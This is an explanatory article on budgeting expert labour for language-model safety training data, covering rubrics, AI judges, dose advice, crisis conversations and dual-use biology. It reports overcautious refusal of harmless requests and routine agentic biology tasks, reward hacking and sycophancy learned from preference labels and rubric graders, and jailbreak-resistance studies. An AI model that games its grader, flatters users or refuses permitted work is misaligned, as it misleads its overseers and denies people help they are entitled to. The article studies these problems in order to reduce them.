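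Two of the three physicians thought the notes improved significantly after the first round, with fewer invented details. In a blind test on 40 other appointments, physicians rated the final model's treatment plans 4.2 out of 5 for how ready they were to use, compared with 4.1 for human doctors' plans. But the test didn't include the model from before the physicians' feedback, so it doesn't measure how much that feedback helped. Gemini, which had no such training, scored highest on every criterion.

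Wang and colleagues also replaced the expert-revised notes in the public dataset they used, because the notes varied so much in format and quality. A panel of physicians agreed on a standard format, and Gemini wrote new notes to fit it. This apparently worked well, but the researchers didn't train a second model on the original notes for comparison.

The missing trial would not be especially expensive. A developer could prepare three sets of chosen answers to the same 1,000 prompts, all following the same policy. Clinicians would write the first set, a model would write the second, and clinicians would edit model-written answers for the third. The rejected answers and the training method would be the same for all three. At the earlier estimates of $186 for a clinician-written pair and $51 for a clinician-edited one, the data would cost about $237,000.

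Other clinicians would rate the three models' answers without knowing which model produced them. The trial would need about 430 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of dangerous answers from 10% to 5%, at the usual level of statistical significance. At five minutes per answer and $125 an hour, the ratings would cost about $13,000. The total of $250,000 is half the price of the smaller data contract in Lambert's example, so a developer considering several such contracts could afford to run the trial first.

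## How to spread a few expert hours over a large dataset

At the earlier prices, $6,500 pays for a 40-hour week of a pharmacist's time, which produces only about 35 usable written pairs in a dataset of 40,000. The pharmacist can influence many more pairs in the same week by correcting a cheap AI judge or writing the criteria it grades by. Researchers have tested several methods of this kind with good results, but mostly with ordinary annotators or language models in place of experts, so how much a developer would save with real experts is still uncertain.

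### A small verified core

To train better reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a small set of human-checked pairs to clean up 40 million pairs from public datasets.

People and language models first worked together for eight rounds. For each pair, a language model wrote notes on the type of task, what the user wanted and how to judge these particular answers. Annotators corrected the notes for some of the pairs and decided which answer was better. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves.

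These human-checked pairs served mainly as a test and as examples. Language models labelled a much larger set, and a reward model trained on those labels. The researchers then tested the reward model on the human-checked pairs and searched the unlabelled data for pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. The number of similar pairs they collected, $k$, depended on $p$, the probability the reward model gave to the correct choice:

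$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets $\lceil\;\rceil$ mean rounding up. If the reward model scores "Give her 10 ml" above the careful paracetamol answer, $p$ is below 0.5 and the search collects eight similar pairs. When $p$ is 0.6 it collects four, and when $p$ is 0.95 it collects one. Several language models then labelled the new pairs by vote, with the most similar human-checked pairs included in their instructions as examples.

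After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs. They processed the remaining tens of millions without human involvement. They kept a pair without another check if the reward model predicted its existing label with high confidence. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, helped with the selection. 26 million pairs remained.

The resulting reward models did very well for their size. One with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, averaged 70.4. Liu and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately and found that careful curation mattered as well as dataset size, and that the human labels, the examples and the strict protocol all helped.

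A pharmacist could supply such a core fairly cheaply, since 200 labels at $17 each cost $3,400. A judge model given her decision about paracetamol may also flag a conversation that omits the strength of an ibuprofen syrup. But the Skywork annotators filled gaps in their knowledge with search engines and chatbots, so the project doesn't show what professional knowledge would add.

The core also has to cover every danger the developer cares about. If none of the human-checked pairs is about a medicine dose, the test won't show that the reward model scores the guess higher, and the search won't target similar pairs. The automatic stage could then make things worse by keeping wrong labels that match the reward model's confident predictions.

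### Choosing which answers to compare

A developer can also save expert time by showing people only the comparisons that would teach the model most. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested several ways of choosing them. Their procedure has five steps, repeated for each batch of prompts:

1. A pool of 30 open models writes answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model estimates a score for each answer and how uncertain that score is.
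3. A selection rule picks two of the answers.
4. A judge decides which of the two is better.
5. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

Several small networks score each answer, and the more they disagree, the more uncertain the score is. One of the new selection rules, DeltaUCB, picks the two answers that could plausibly differ most in quality. Suppose answer A has an estimated score between 0.8 and 1.2, answer B between −0.5 and 1.5, and answer C between −0.3 and −0.1. DeltaUCB picks B and C, because B could be as good as 1.5 and C as bad as −0.3, a difference of 1.8. A and C have the midpoints that are furthest apart, but B's score is more uncertain than A's, so comparing B with C also helps to settle how good B is.

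Melikidze and colleagues report matching or beating fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. If the same were true of expert labels, a developer who planned to buy 2,700 of them for about $46,000 could instead buy 450 for under $8,000. However, a large language model did all the judging in these experiments, and the tests of the trained models covered mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat.

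One reason to expect a smaller saving on safety data is that the small networks all use the same frozen model's representation of an answer. If that representation doesn't distinguish between the two strengths of paracetamol, the networks may all give the guess a high score, and the system will treat that score as reliable even though the answer is dangerous.

The other reason is that DeltaUCB selects pairs with large estimated differences in quality, which people without professional training can often judge. Comparing a clear answer with a rambling one may teach the model a lot, but a developer shouldn't pay a pharmacist to do it. Expert time is best spent on pairs where an expert and a cheaper judge would choose differently, and a large difference in estimated quality doesn't identify those pairs.

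### Deciding who labels what

The simplest way to divide the pairs between the expert and the AI judge is by topic. If 1% of a 40,000-pair dataset is about medicine doses, a pharmacist can label all 400 of those pairs for $6,800, while the AI judge labels the rest for less than $400. If the developer instead gave her 400 pairs at random, only about four would be about doses.

Topic rules miss dangers that nobody has thought of. A developer can also send the expert any pair on which two AI judges disagree, but this misses the mistakes that both judges make. It therefore makes sense to have the expert also review a random sample, which can reveal problems that both methods miss. If the AI judge makes a particular kind of mistake in 3% of pairs, a random sample of 100 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one such mistake. Having the expert review those 100 pairs costs $1,700.

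### Correcting a biased judge

A random sample can reveal the AI judge's mistakes, and *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use it to correct the training as well. AI judges are known to favour longer answers, whichever answer comes first, and answers from models like themselves.

Their main method is called debiased DPO. The developer calculates the usual DPO loss from the AI labels, then estimates how far those labels distort the loss, using pairs that have both an AI label and a trusted human label. Subtracting the estimated distortion gives the corrected loss:

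$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j) - \ell_j(z_j)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs with only an AI label, and $n$ is the number that a trusted person also labeled. The AI judge's choice is $\hat z$, the trusted person's choice is $z$, and $\ell(z)$ is the DPO loss for a pair if $z$ is the correct choice. The weight $w$ is 1 if the same model wrote the answers in both sets.

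Take 10,000 comparisons between careful dose answers and confident guesses, and treat them all as alike. The AI judge picks the careful answer in only 10% of them. A pharmacist labels another 100 such pairs and picks the careful answer in 95. The AI judge picks it in 12 of the same 100, so it understates the careful answer's share of wins by 83 percentage points. Adding those 83 points to the original 10% gives 93%, and the corrected loss becomes

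$$\hat L = -0.93\log\sigma(d) - 0.07\log\sigma(-d)$$

where $d$ is the careful answer's implied score minus the guess's. This loss is lowest when $d$ is about 2.6, so training now favours the careful answer. With the AI labels alone, it was lowest at −2.2. Simply adding the pharmacist's 100 labels to the 10,000 AI labels would have changed very little, because the careful answer would still win less than 11% of the comparisons.

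In this example, though, the developer hardly needed the AI labels. The pharmacist's labels gave an estimate of 95% by themselves, with less random error than the corrected figure. AI labels help when the judge is usually right. Suppose the pharmacist would pick each kind of answer half the time, the AI judge's mistakes are equally common in both directions, and there are plenty of AI labels. The gain in precision is then

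$$\frac{\text{variance of the expert's labels}}{\text{share of pairs on which the two disagree}} = \frac{0.25}{0.10} = 2.5$$

if they disagree on 10% of pairs. That makes 100 expert labels as informative as 250. If they disagree on 25%, the gain disappears, and beyond that the AI labels only add noise. The AI judge in Google's comparison of human and AI feedback disagreed with people on harmlessness about 28% of the time, which would be slightly too often. This calculation covers a single proportion, however. A model has to learn about many kinds of prompt, and 100 expert labels can't cover them all.

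The weight matters if different writers produced the two sets of answers. To calculate it, the developer divides each answer's probability under the model behind the AI-labelled data by its probability under the source of the trusted data, then multiplies the results for the two answers in the pair. A model is very unlikely to produce the exact text a pharmacist would write, so a pair containing that text has a weight close to zero and adds almost nothing to the correction. Experts should therefore label model-written answers, rather than write new ones, when the goal is to correct an AI judge.

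The 100 pairs also have to be typical of the other 10,000. If the developer chose them because the AI judge was uncertain or because they concern medicines, the correction will be wrong for everything else. To fix this, the developer can record each pair's chance of selection and give more weight to the pairs that were less likely to be picked, or more simply, use only the random sample. The method also treats the trusted labels as correct, so a single pharmacist's personal habits would count as the truth.

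Xia and colleagues tested the method on writing text with a given sentiment, summarizing and holding short conversations. It performed nearly as well as training on human labels alone and better than simply mixing human and AI labels. They also propose a second version that estimates the probability of each preference directly, without relying on the Bradley–Terry formula. They describe this version as more robust, but debiased DPO as more practical for large datasets.

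### Writing answers or comparing them

All of these methods use the expert as a judge. According to Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) in *Balancing the Budget*, whether a developer should also pay the expert to write depends partly on the size of the budget. They trained models more than 1,000 times on 100 to 20,000 examples, split in different proportions between SFT answers and preference pairs. The tasks were summarising, giving helpful answers, following instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

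With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, the best results usually came from spending most of the budget on preference pairs, for example three for every SFT answer. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters for SFT.

Skipping SFT entirely worked badly in mathematics. The untrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, and even 10,000 preference pairs didn't reliably teach it to show its working in the required format. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on SFT first solved this and improved results on analytical tests by 15–20%. If a model never asks about the strength of a medicine, this result supports starting with SFT on a few written answers.

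These proportions assume that an SFT answer and a preference pair cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o produce data for the mathematics task, an SFT answer cost about twice as much as a preference label. With experts, a written answer costs about eleven times as much as a label, so a team that bought three labels for every answer would spend nearly four-fifths of its money on the answers. A $50,000 budget would buy about 210 answers and 630 labels. That is under 1,000 examples in total, so the experiments suggest spending the whole budget on answers for SFT.

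A developer of an existing chatbot might reasonably spend less on writing than this suggests. Raghavendra and colleagues started from models with no earlier SFT, which had to learn basics such as how to format an answer. A chatbot has already learned these and may need written answers only for the few desired behaviours it never produces.

### A reason with each preference

An expert who compares two answers usually knows why one is better, but an ordinary label doesn't record the reason. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had people give a reason with each preference and used it to adjust the label's strength.

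The researchers first trained a simulator of a car-racing game on recordings of earlier drives. A user drove in the simulator for a few minutes, then compared pairs of short clips from those drives and gave a reason for each choice. The researchers then trained a reward model on these answers, and the car used it to plan its route.

The label $\mu$ might be 1 if the user prefers a clip because the other one is unsafe, and 0.75 if the user prefers it for any other reason. The loss has the same form as the one for split votes among psychiatrists, with $\mu$ as the preferred clip's share of the vote. For an ordinary preference, the loss is lowest when the preferred clip scores 1.1 higher than the other. For a safety preference, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the two scores much further apart. A developer could use the same loss for a reward model that scores text.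 If a pharmacist prefers an answer because the other could cause an overdose, $\mu$ would be 1, and if she prefers it because it reads better, 0.75. The method also allows several kinds of safety reason, each with its own weight.

Kazantzidis and colleagues found that safety reasons could significantly improve driving safety or prioritize the kind of safety a user cared about most, though performance or other kinds of safety sometimes got worse. This is encouraging but only loosely related evidence, because anyone can see a car drive onto the grass, while most people would miss the danger in "Give her 10 ml".

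A menu of reasons is still worth trying because it is cheap. If choosing a reason adds ten seconds to a five-minute comparison, the $17 label costs about 60 cents more. The menu would also help with the many pairs in which clinicians prefer one answer but consider both equally harmless. It should be compulsory, though, because clinicians on the MedArena platform gave a reason for fewer than one in ten of their choices.

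### Physicians' criteria as a training signal

A rubric is the most detailed way of recording an expert's reasons. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, an OpenAI test with 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, nearly ten per conversation, covering qualities such as accuracy, communication and awareness of context. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature in The Verge, describes one conversation about an unresponsive neighbour. A model gets credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and is graded on 16 more criteria.

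HealthBench tests models, but a developer can use rubrics of the same kind for training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a grader model marks which criteria each answer meets. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A simple way to calculate the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{p_i>0} p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The bottom line adds up only the positive points, so an answer that meets all the good criteria and none of the bad ones scores 1. A short rubric for the paracetamol question might look like this:

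| Criterion | Points | Careful answer | "Give her 10 ml" | "I cannot give medical advice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishes the strength of the medicine | 8 | Yes | No | No |
| Says whom to ask if the label is unclear | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a volume without knowing the strength | −8 | No | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **−0.58** | **0.08** |

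Unlike a preference label, these scores show that the refusal is also a poor answer, but training can still reward it. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in the infertility study, makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its group of answers. If the model writes three guesses and one refusal, the average is −0.42, and training makes the refusal more likely. With enough such groups, the model could learn to refuse dose questions.

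To avoid this, the model has to write a good answer now and then. If one in ten of its answers includes a question about the strength, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one such answer. At one in a hundred, the chance is only 8%. A pharmacist's written answers could help, because SFT on them would make the question more common before training with the rubric begins.

Most of the evidence that such training works comes from companies that sell it. Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, reports that language models wrote better rubrics when they had a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model, and that these rubrics produced significantly better models. If that is right, experts could write only the reference answers and leave most of the rubrics to a language model. But Scale AI groups experts' answers with those of stronger models, so its result doesn't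 show whether the expert is needed. Its paper *Enterprise Reinforcement Learning with Rubrics as Rewards* also reports that a small, 4-billion-parameter model trained on rubric scores beat GPT-4.1 on a set of legal analysis tasks.

Training on rubric scores can also lead to reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues study two forms of it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A model may exploit weaknesses in the grader, for example with a phrase that the grader wrongly accepts as meeting a criterion. Or it may actually meet every criterion but get worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. To detect this, they train with one grader and test with three leading models from different families. A developer can use the same test, but a developer of a medical model should also ask a clinician to read some of the highest-scoring answers, because all three language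 models may miss the same omission.

### One rubric against one written pair

A good rubric can take much longer to write than a good answer. Workers who write rubrics told The Verge that it isn't unusual to spend ten hours or more on one. At $125 an hour, with the same discards and fee as before, ten hours cost about $2,000, as much as eleven written pairs. The four-line rubric above would cost about $150, slightly less than a pair, if it took half an hour to write and 15 minutes to review.

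| | One written pair | One rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $186 | $150 for a short one, $2,000 for a ten-hour one |
| Amount of training signal | One comparison, plus one answer for SFT | A score for every answer the model writes to that prompt |
| With a newer model | The chosen answer is still useful, but the rejected one may be out of date | Still works, unless the new model finds a way to exploit it |
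| When guidance changes | An expert rewrites the answer | An expert changes the affected criteria |
| What it leaves out | Which part of the answer mattered, and how much | How to put the answer into words, and anything not on the list |

The rubric's main advantage is that it can be reused. If a model writes eight answers to a prompt on each of three passes through the data, the same rubric can be used to score all 24. Even with ten criteria, at less than a cent per check, the grading costs under $2.40. Some criteria also apply to other prompts. "Establishes the strength" is just as useful for ibuprofen syrup, so an expert can write it once for a whole group of medicines. OpenAI's rule-based rewards similarly used one set of statements for each type of response.

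A grader following a rubric can also reject a good answer that the rubric's writer didn't expect. Suppose the model tells the parent to give 10 ml if the bottle says 120 mg per 5 ml, and to call a pharmacist if it says 250 mg, because that product is for older children. This may be more useful than a question, since the parent can act at once. But a strict grader could take off eight points because the answer gives a volume without knowing the strength. A pharmacist comparing this answer with the guess would see that it is better.

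Adding up points can also give a high score to an answer that leaves out something essential. If all 19 criteria for the unresponsive neighbour counted equally, an answer that left out CPR could still score 95%. An answer that fails an essential criterion should get no credit for the rest. The expert has to decide which criteria are essential, which is probably a better use of ten minutes than adding five more minor items.

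A written answer also conveys things that are hard to put in a rubric. For example, a psychiatrist can show how to ask a frightened person about suicide without sounding like they are reading from a form. A rubric can require the model to ask directly and be warm, but the model may learn to add a sympathetic sentence before the same cold question. A few dozen good examples may teach this kind of skill better than a longer rubric.

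### Why AI companies now buy rubrics

The largest developers have adopted rubrics on a large scale. People in the data industry told The Verge that AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, containing millions of criteria in total. At $2,000 each, 100,000 rubrics would cost about $200 million, so many of them probably take much less time to write than a $2,000 rubric. Investors and insiders estimate that total spending on training data exceeded $10 billion in 2025, most of it by about five companies.

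*Feeding the machine* gives two reasons for the change from preference labels to rubrics. First, preference labels were a crude signal. Models learned tricks such as telling users they had made an excellent point, and even when experts did the judging, the answers often just sounded more expert. Second, reinforcement learning was working very well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Rubrics are an attempt to create a similar check for work such as legal advice or medicine.

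The change seems to have continued in 2026. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported in February that Scale AI was working mostly on reinforcement learning. Scale AI sells data for this purpose, so its account isn't neutral, but it fits what The Verge heard from other suppliers.

Written answers may still be valuable even though companies are placing large orders for rubrics. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, told The Verge that companies still buy the older kinds of data and that the different kinds are almost complementary. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the AI company Cohere, doubts that a single reward can capture several conflicting values. Such conflicts are common in safety data. For example, a reply to a suicidal user has to be direct without being cold, and a total score can't show whether the model got that balance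 right or earned its points on other criteria.

### Planning one expert's week

A developer with only 40 hours of a pharmacist's time could combine several of these methods. Writing 200 labels at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, and writing 20 answers at 40 minutes each takes about 13, which leaves 10 hours for rubrics. None of the studies above tested this combination, and the right proportions depend on how good the AI judge already is.

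For that reason, it makes sense for the pharmacist to begin by labelling a random sample of 100 dose pairs and choosing a reason from the menu for each, which takes about eight hours. If she and the AI judge agree on 95 of them, the developer can leave most of the other labelling to the judge and give her more time to write. If they agree on only 60, she should look at the reasons for the other 40. If most of those reasons concern the strength of the medicine, adding one criterion to the judge's instructions might correct more labels than she could check in the rest of the week.

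## Which safety-critical tasks justify the expense

The money for a week of a pharmacist's time could instead buy a week of a psychiatrist's or a lawyer's. A developer can compare these options with a break-even rule. By that rule, expert-written pairs are probably worth buying for medicine doses and for long conversations with people in crisis. For most other tasks, a rubric, some expert review or cheap data is better value.

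### A break-even rule

Expert-written pairs pay for themselves when

$$C_{\text{expert}} - C_{\text{cheap}} < N \times (p_{\text{cheap}} - p_{\text{expert}}) \times H$$

The left-hand side is the extra cost of the expert pairs over the best cheap source, including policy, review and upkeep. $N$ is the number of exposures, meaning conversations in which the model could make the mistake, over the data's useful life, which ends when the guidance changes or a newer model makes the data unnecessary. $p_{\text{cheap}}$ and $p_{\text{expert}}$ are the model's failure rates after training on each kind of data. $H$ is the average harm of one failure in dollars, including the many that cause no harm.

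Expert pairs have to be compared with the best cheap alternative rather than with the untrained model. If expert pairs cut failures from 10% to 1.5% but AI-written pairs would have cut them to 2%, the experts contributed only half a percentage point.

Suppose a health app wants 500 written pairs about children's medicines. At the earlier estimates, they cost about $133,000 with fixed costs. The other numbers in this example are invented:

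- The cheap alternative costs $3,000, so the extra cost is $130,000.
- Parents ask 200,000 relevant questions a year, and the data lasts 18 months, which makes 300,000 exposures.
- The failure rate is 2% with cheap data and 1.5% with expert pairs, so the experts prevent 1,500 bad answers.
- One bad answer in 200 leads to a $2,000 emergency visit, and one in 100,000 leads to a death, which the developer values at $10 million. The average harm is $10 + $100 = $110.

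The benefit is 1,500 × $110 = $165,000, slightly more than the pairs cost, so they are worth buying. Changing one term at a time gives very different answers.

| Term | Invented range | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 150,000 to 600,000 | $82,500 to $330,000 |
| Fall in the failure rate | 0 to 1.5 points | $0 to $495,000 |
| Harm per failure | $20 to $1,010 | $30,000 to $1,515,000 |

Harm per failure has the widest range, because most of it comes from deaths that are too rare to count. But the decision depends most on how much the expert pairs lower the failure rate, and they can leave it unchanged or raise it. A large chatbot might have 100 times as many exposures. Even at $20 of harm per failure, its expert pairs would pay for themselves by preventing one bad answer in about 4,600. At that scale the price hardly matters, and the developer mainly needs to know whether expert pairs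 improve on the cheap data at all.

This is hard to measure. A developer would need about 10,800 answers from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%. Paying pharmacists about $17 to rate each of the 21,600 answers would cost about $367,000, nearly three times as much as the pairs.

### Whether to price a death

Many people would object to the $10 million figure. They might say that a child's life has no price, and that a company has an obvious reason to choose a low figure when someone else bears the loss.

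The second point is a good reason to let outsiders check the figures. Despite the first, the developer still has to decide whether to spend the next $130,000 on dose questions or on conversations with suicidal users. It can often decide without putting a dollar value on each harm. In the example, the pairs prevent 0.015 expected deaths and 7.5 emergency visits. If a crisis project at the same price would prevent 0.1 deaths, it is the better choice under any reasonable value for an emergency visit.

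To compare harms that differ in kind, such as a death and an eviction, a developer has to put a price on each. The developer can also set a maximum failure rate for every dangerous task first, and use the rule only to divide the remaining budget.

The rule is least useful for catastrophes. If one answer in a billion contributed to an attack that cost $1 trillion, the harm per answer would be $1,000. But nobody can estimate a one-in-a-billion chance to within a factor of 100, so the harm per answer could just as well be $10 or $100,000.

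### Five tests

Since developers can seldom measure every term, they need signs that expert pairs are likely to pay. These five follow from the rule:

1. **Lay people and AI judges miss the mistake.** If they can see it, cheap labels will correct it and the experts will add almost nothing.
2. **Experts agree on the right answer.** Otherwise the model may learn one writer's habits without becoming safer.
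3. **No later safeguard catches the failure.** A filter that blocks most bad answers lowers the average harm of each one.
4. **The standard is stable.** A pair that goes out of date in six months has fewer exposures over which to repay its cost.
5. **A few hundred or a few thousand pairs are enough.** At $186 each, 2,000 pairs cost $372,000, and 200,000 would cost $37 million.

A task doesn't have to pass all five tests. An unstable standard makes expert data more expensive, but it can still be worth buying if the harm is large. If anyone can see the mistake, though, expert data isn't worth paying for, because the expert has nothing to add.

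### How few pairs are enough

Several experiments suggest that models can learn safer behaviour from small datasets. The most relevant, *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), used DPO to make four models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. Three of the models made most of their improvement within the first 2,000 samples, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

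Careful selection can further reduce the number of examples needed. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples made models about as safe as the full set of 40,000. When a language model chose the examples instead, it took 5,616 to get a similar result.

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless requests that look harmful. They chose the harmful requests to cover as many kinds of risk as possible in few words. The table gives average results for a model based on Llama 3.1.

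| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's selected set | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

Li and colleagues emphasise that their small set had the best overall balance, but it was not the safest, and its lead over TRIDENT-Edge comes entirely from fewer unnecessary refusals. For expert data, the two TRIDENT-Edge rows are more informative, because eight times as many examples hardly changed safety. With WildJailbreak, more data still helped a good deal.

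All of these experiments mainly taught models to refuse, which most models can already do. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, and they think the training may mainly activate knowledge the model already has. *SafeSteer* (2026) needed only 100 samples, but its method requires a model that can already refuse.

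Teaching a model knowledge it lacks probably takes more data than training it to use knowledge it already has. A developer can cheaply check whether a model knows, for example, which strengths children's paracetamol comes in by asking it. If it answers correctly, a few hundred pairs may be enough to train it to use that knowledge when a parent asks for a dose. If it doesn't know, the developer would do better to give it access to current guidance.

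Training a model in broad judgement also takes far more data than training it in one narrow behaviour. For the Skywork reward models, Liu and colleagues had people verify up to 500,000 pairs, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. At $17 each, 500,000 expert labels would cost $8.5 million.

Xie and colleagues also found that training on even a small dataset can weaken a model's reasoning. Training on short refusals that the model hadn't written raised its safety score from 38.3% to 99.5% but lowered its reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first restated the training examples in its own words, its reasoning accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and its safety score still reached 96.3%. A developer could have a model restate a pharmacist's answers in the same way, as long as somebody checks that the doses haven't changed.

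### Suicidal crisis and psychosis

Recognising a cruel reply to a suicidal message doesn't take an expert, and current models seldom write one. In a December 2025 post on its users' well-being, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of scenarios involving longer conversations. Although these are the company's own tests, they suggest that paying psychiatrists to write replies to single messages would do little to improve current models.

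Psychosis is harder because the natural mistake is to agree with the user. Anthropic gave its models older conversations in which an earlier model may have told users what they wanted to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. These conversations weren't specifically about delusions, but a user who believes the neighbours are listening through the walls needs both warmth and pushback. A lay rater may well prefer the reply that agrees. A psychiatrist can show how to take the fear seriously without confirming the belief, which is hard to describe in a rubric.

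Later safeguards help only a little. Claude.ai has a classifier, a small model that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and triggers a banner with crisis resources, but the user still reads the reply above the banner. Changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, is a cheaper remedy. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that some responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse and that changes to the system prompt largely fixed this, though it still planned to address the problem in training. A psychiatrist's first few hours may therefore be best spent on the system prompt.

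The weakest point is expert agreement, since psychiatrists can disagree sharply about these replies unless they share a detailed policy. Success is also hard to measure. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI's mental health scores measure only whether a reply broke the company's policy, not whether it helped the user. If so, a developer who used those scores in the break-even rule would be valuing policy compliance rather than help to users.

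The best purchase is probably a few hundred expert-written replies to long conversations, all written under one policy and checked against a rubric like VERA-MH's. If each reply takes 90 minutes to write and 30 minutes to review, 300 of them cost about $122,000.

### Medicine doses and triage

Questions about medicine doses meet the five tests best. A lay reader can't spot the error in "Give her 10 ml", pharmacists who follow the same guidance can look up the answer, and often nobody checks the chatbot's advice before a parent gives the medicine.

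The standard is less stable, because doses and products change. But the model will still need to ask about the strength of the medicine, so pairs that teach it to ask for missing facts should stay useful much longer than pairs that teach it particular doses. The model can look up doses in current guidance when it needs them.

Triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) is a choice between a few options, so an expert can express most of what they know in a label. That leaves less reason to pay for writing. In the trial by Savage and colleagues, one doctor's labels for patients' messages were enough to improve how well one of the two models judged urgency.

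Rubrics are an obvious choice for general medical advice, but they can reward length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A developer who trains on such a rubric without a similar penalty may get a model that buries the important question in a page of advice.

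### Dual-use biology and chemistry

Dual-use research can serve both medicine and weapons. A rejected answer on this subject would be dangerous because it is accurate, unlike one about paracetamol, which is dangerous because it is wrong. To write a realistic rejected answer about dual-use research, a specialist would have to give correct information that nobody should explain to the public.

The finished text would pass through the writer's computer, the data company, a reviewer and the developer, and any of them could leak it. Anyone who obtained the dataset could also swap the chosen and rejected labels and train a model to give the harmful answers.

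The rejected answers could cause trouble even if they never leaked, because the model is trained on them, and making an answer less likely doesn't prove that training removes its contents from the model. *Deep Ignorance* (Biderman, 2025) investigates filtering dual-use text out of training data so that models never learn it, partly because existing safety training is easy to undo. Training on harmful answers written by a specialist puts some of that text back.

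Crook and Pannu (2026) report that more than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology. But Pannu told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026), so a contractor has no agreed limit to follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends against sharing data used to improve a model's performance on biology tests, even with trusted networks of researchers (*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*, 2025).

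Developers have said a little about using specialists for work other than writing preference pairs. OpenAI reports in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that biosecurity experts helped with its threat model and policies, and that trainers with master's degrees and PhDs in biology helped create and validate its evaluation data. It also found that most people skilled at breaking safeguards can't judge how harmful a biological answer is, while most biologists have no experience breaking safeguards. For the most sophisticated tests, it forms teams with people from both groups.

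Specialists can also write prompts without writing any harmful answers. For SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 15 experts with PhDs wrote 542 prompts and approved them by consensus over three rounds. A model should refuse 249 for everyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers and always answer the other 144. Across 52 models, refusal rates for the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Nearly all models answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and the cautious models made most of their mistakes on borderline prompts.

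AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, may have more trouble telling routine tasks from hazardous ones. For LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 14 experts wrote 61 routine research tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. Many of the 16 systems tested refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones.

Both results suggest paying specialists to decide where the boundary between safe and dangerous requests lies. For a safe request near that boundary, they can write a useful answer as the chosen response and an unnecessary refusal, which is harmless to write, as the rejected one. For a dangerous request, a refusal can be used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which doesn't require a rejected answer.

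The standard also keeps changing. During the three months in which SecureBio finished its work, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% because Google had added refusals outside the model. Such safeguards reduce what the pairs have to achieve, but they don't always stop harmful answers. Scale Labs found in a study that people without biology training who had AI assistance outperformed trained experts on several biosecurity tests, and that refusals did little to limit their access to relevant information.

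### Cybersecurity requests

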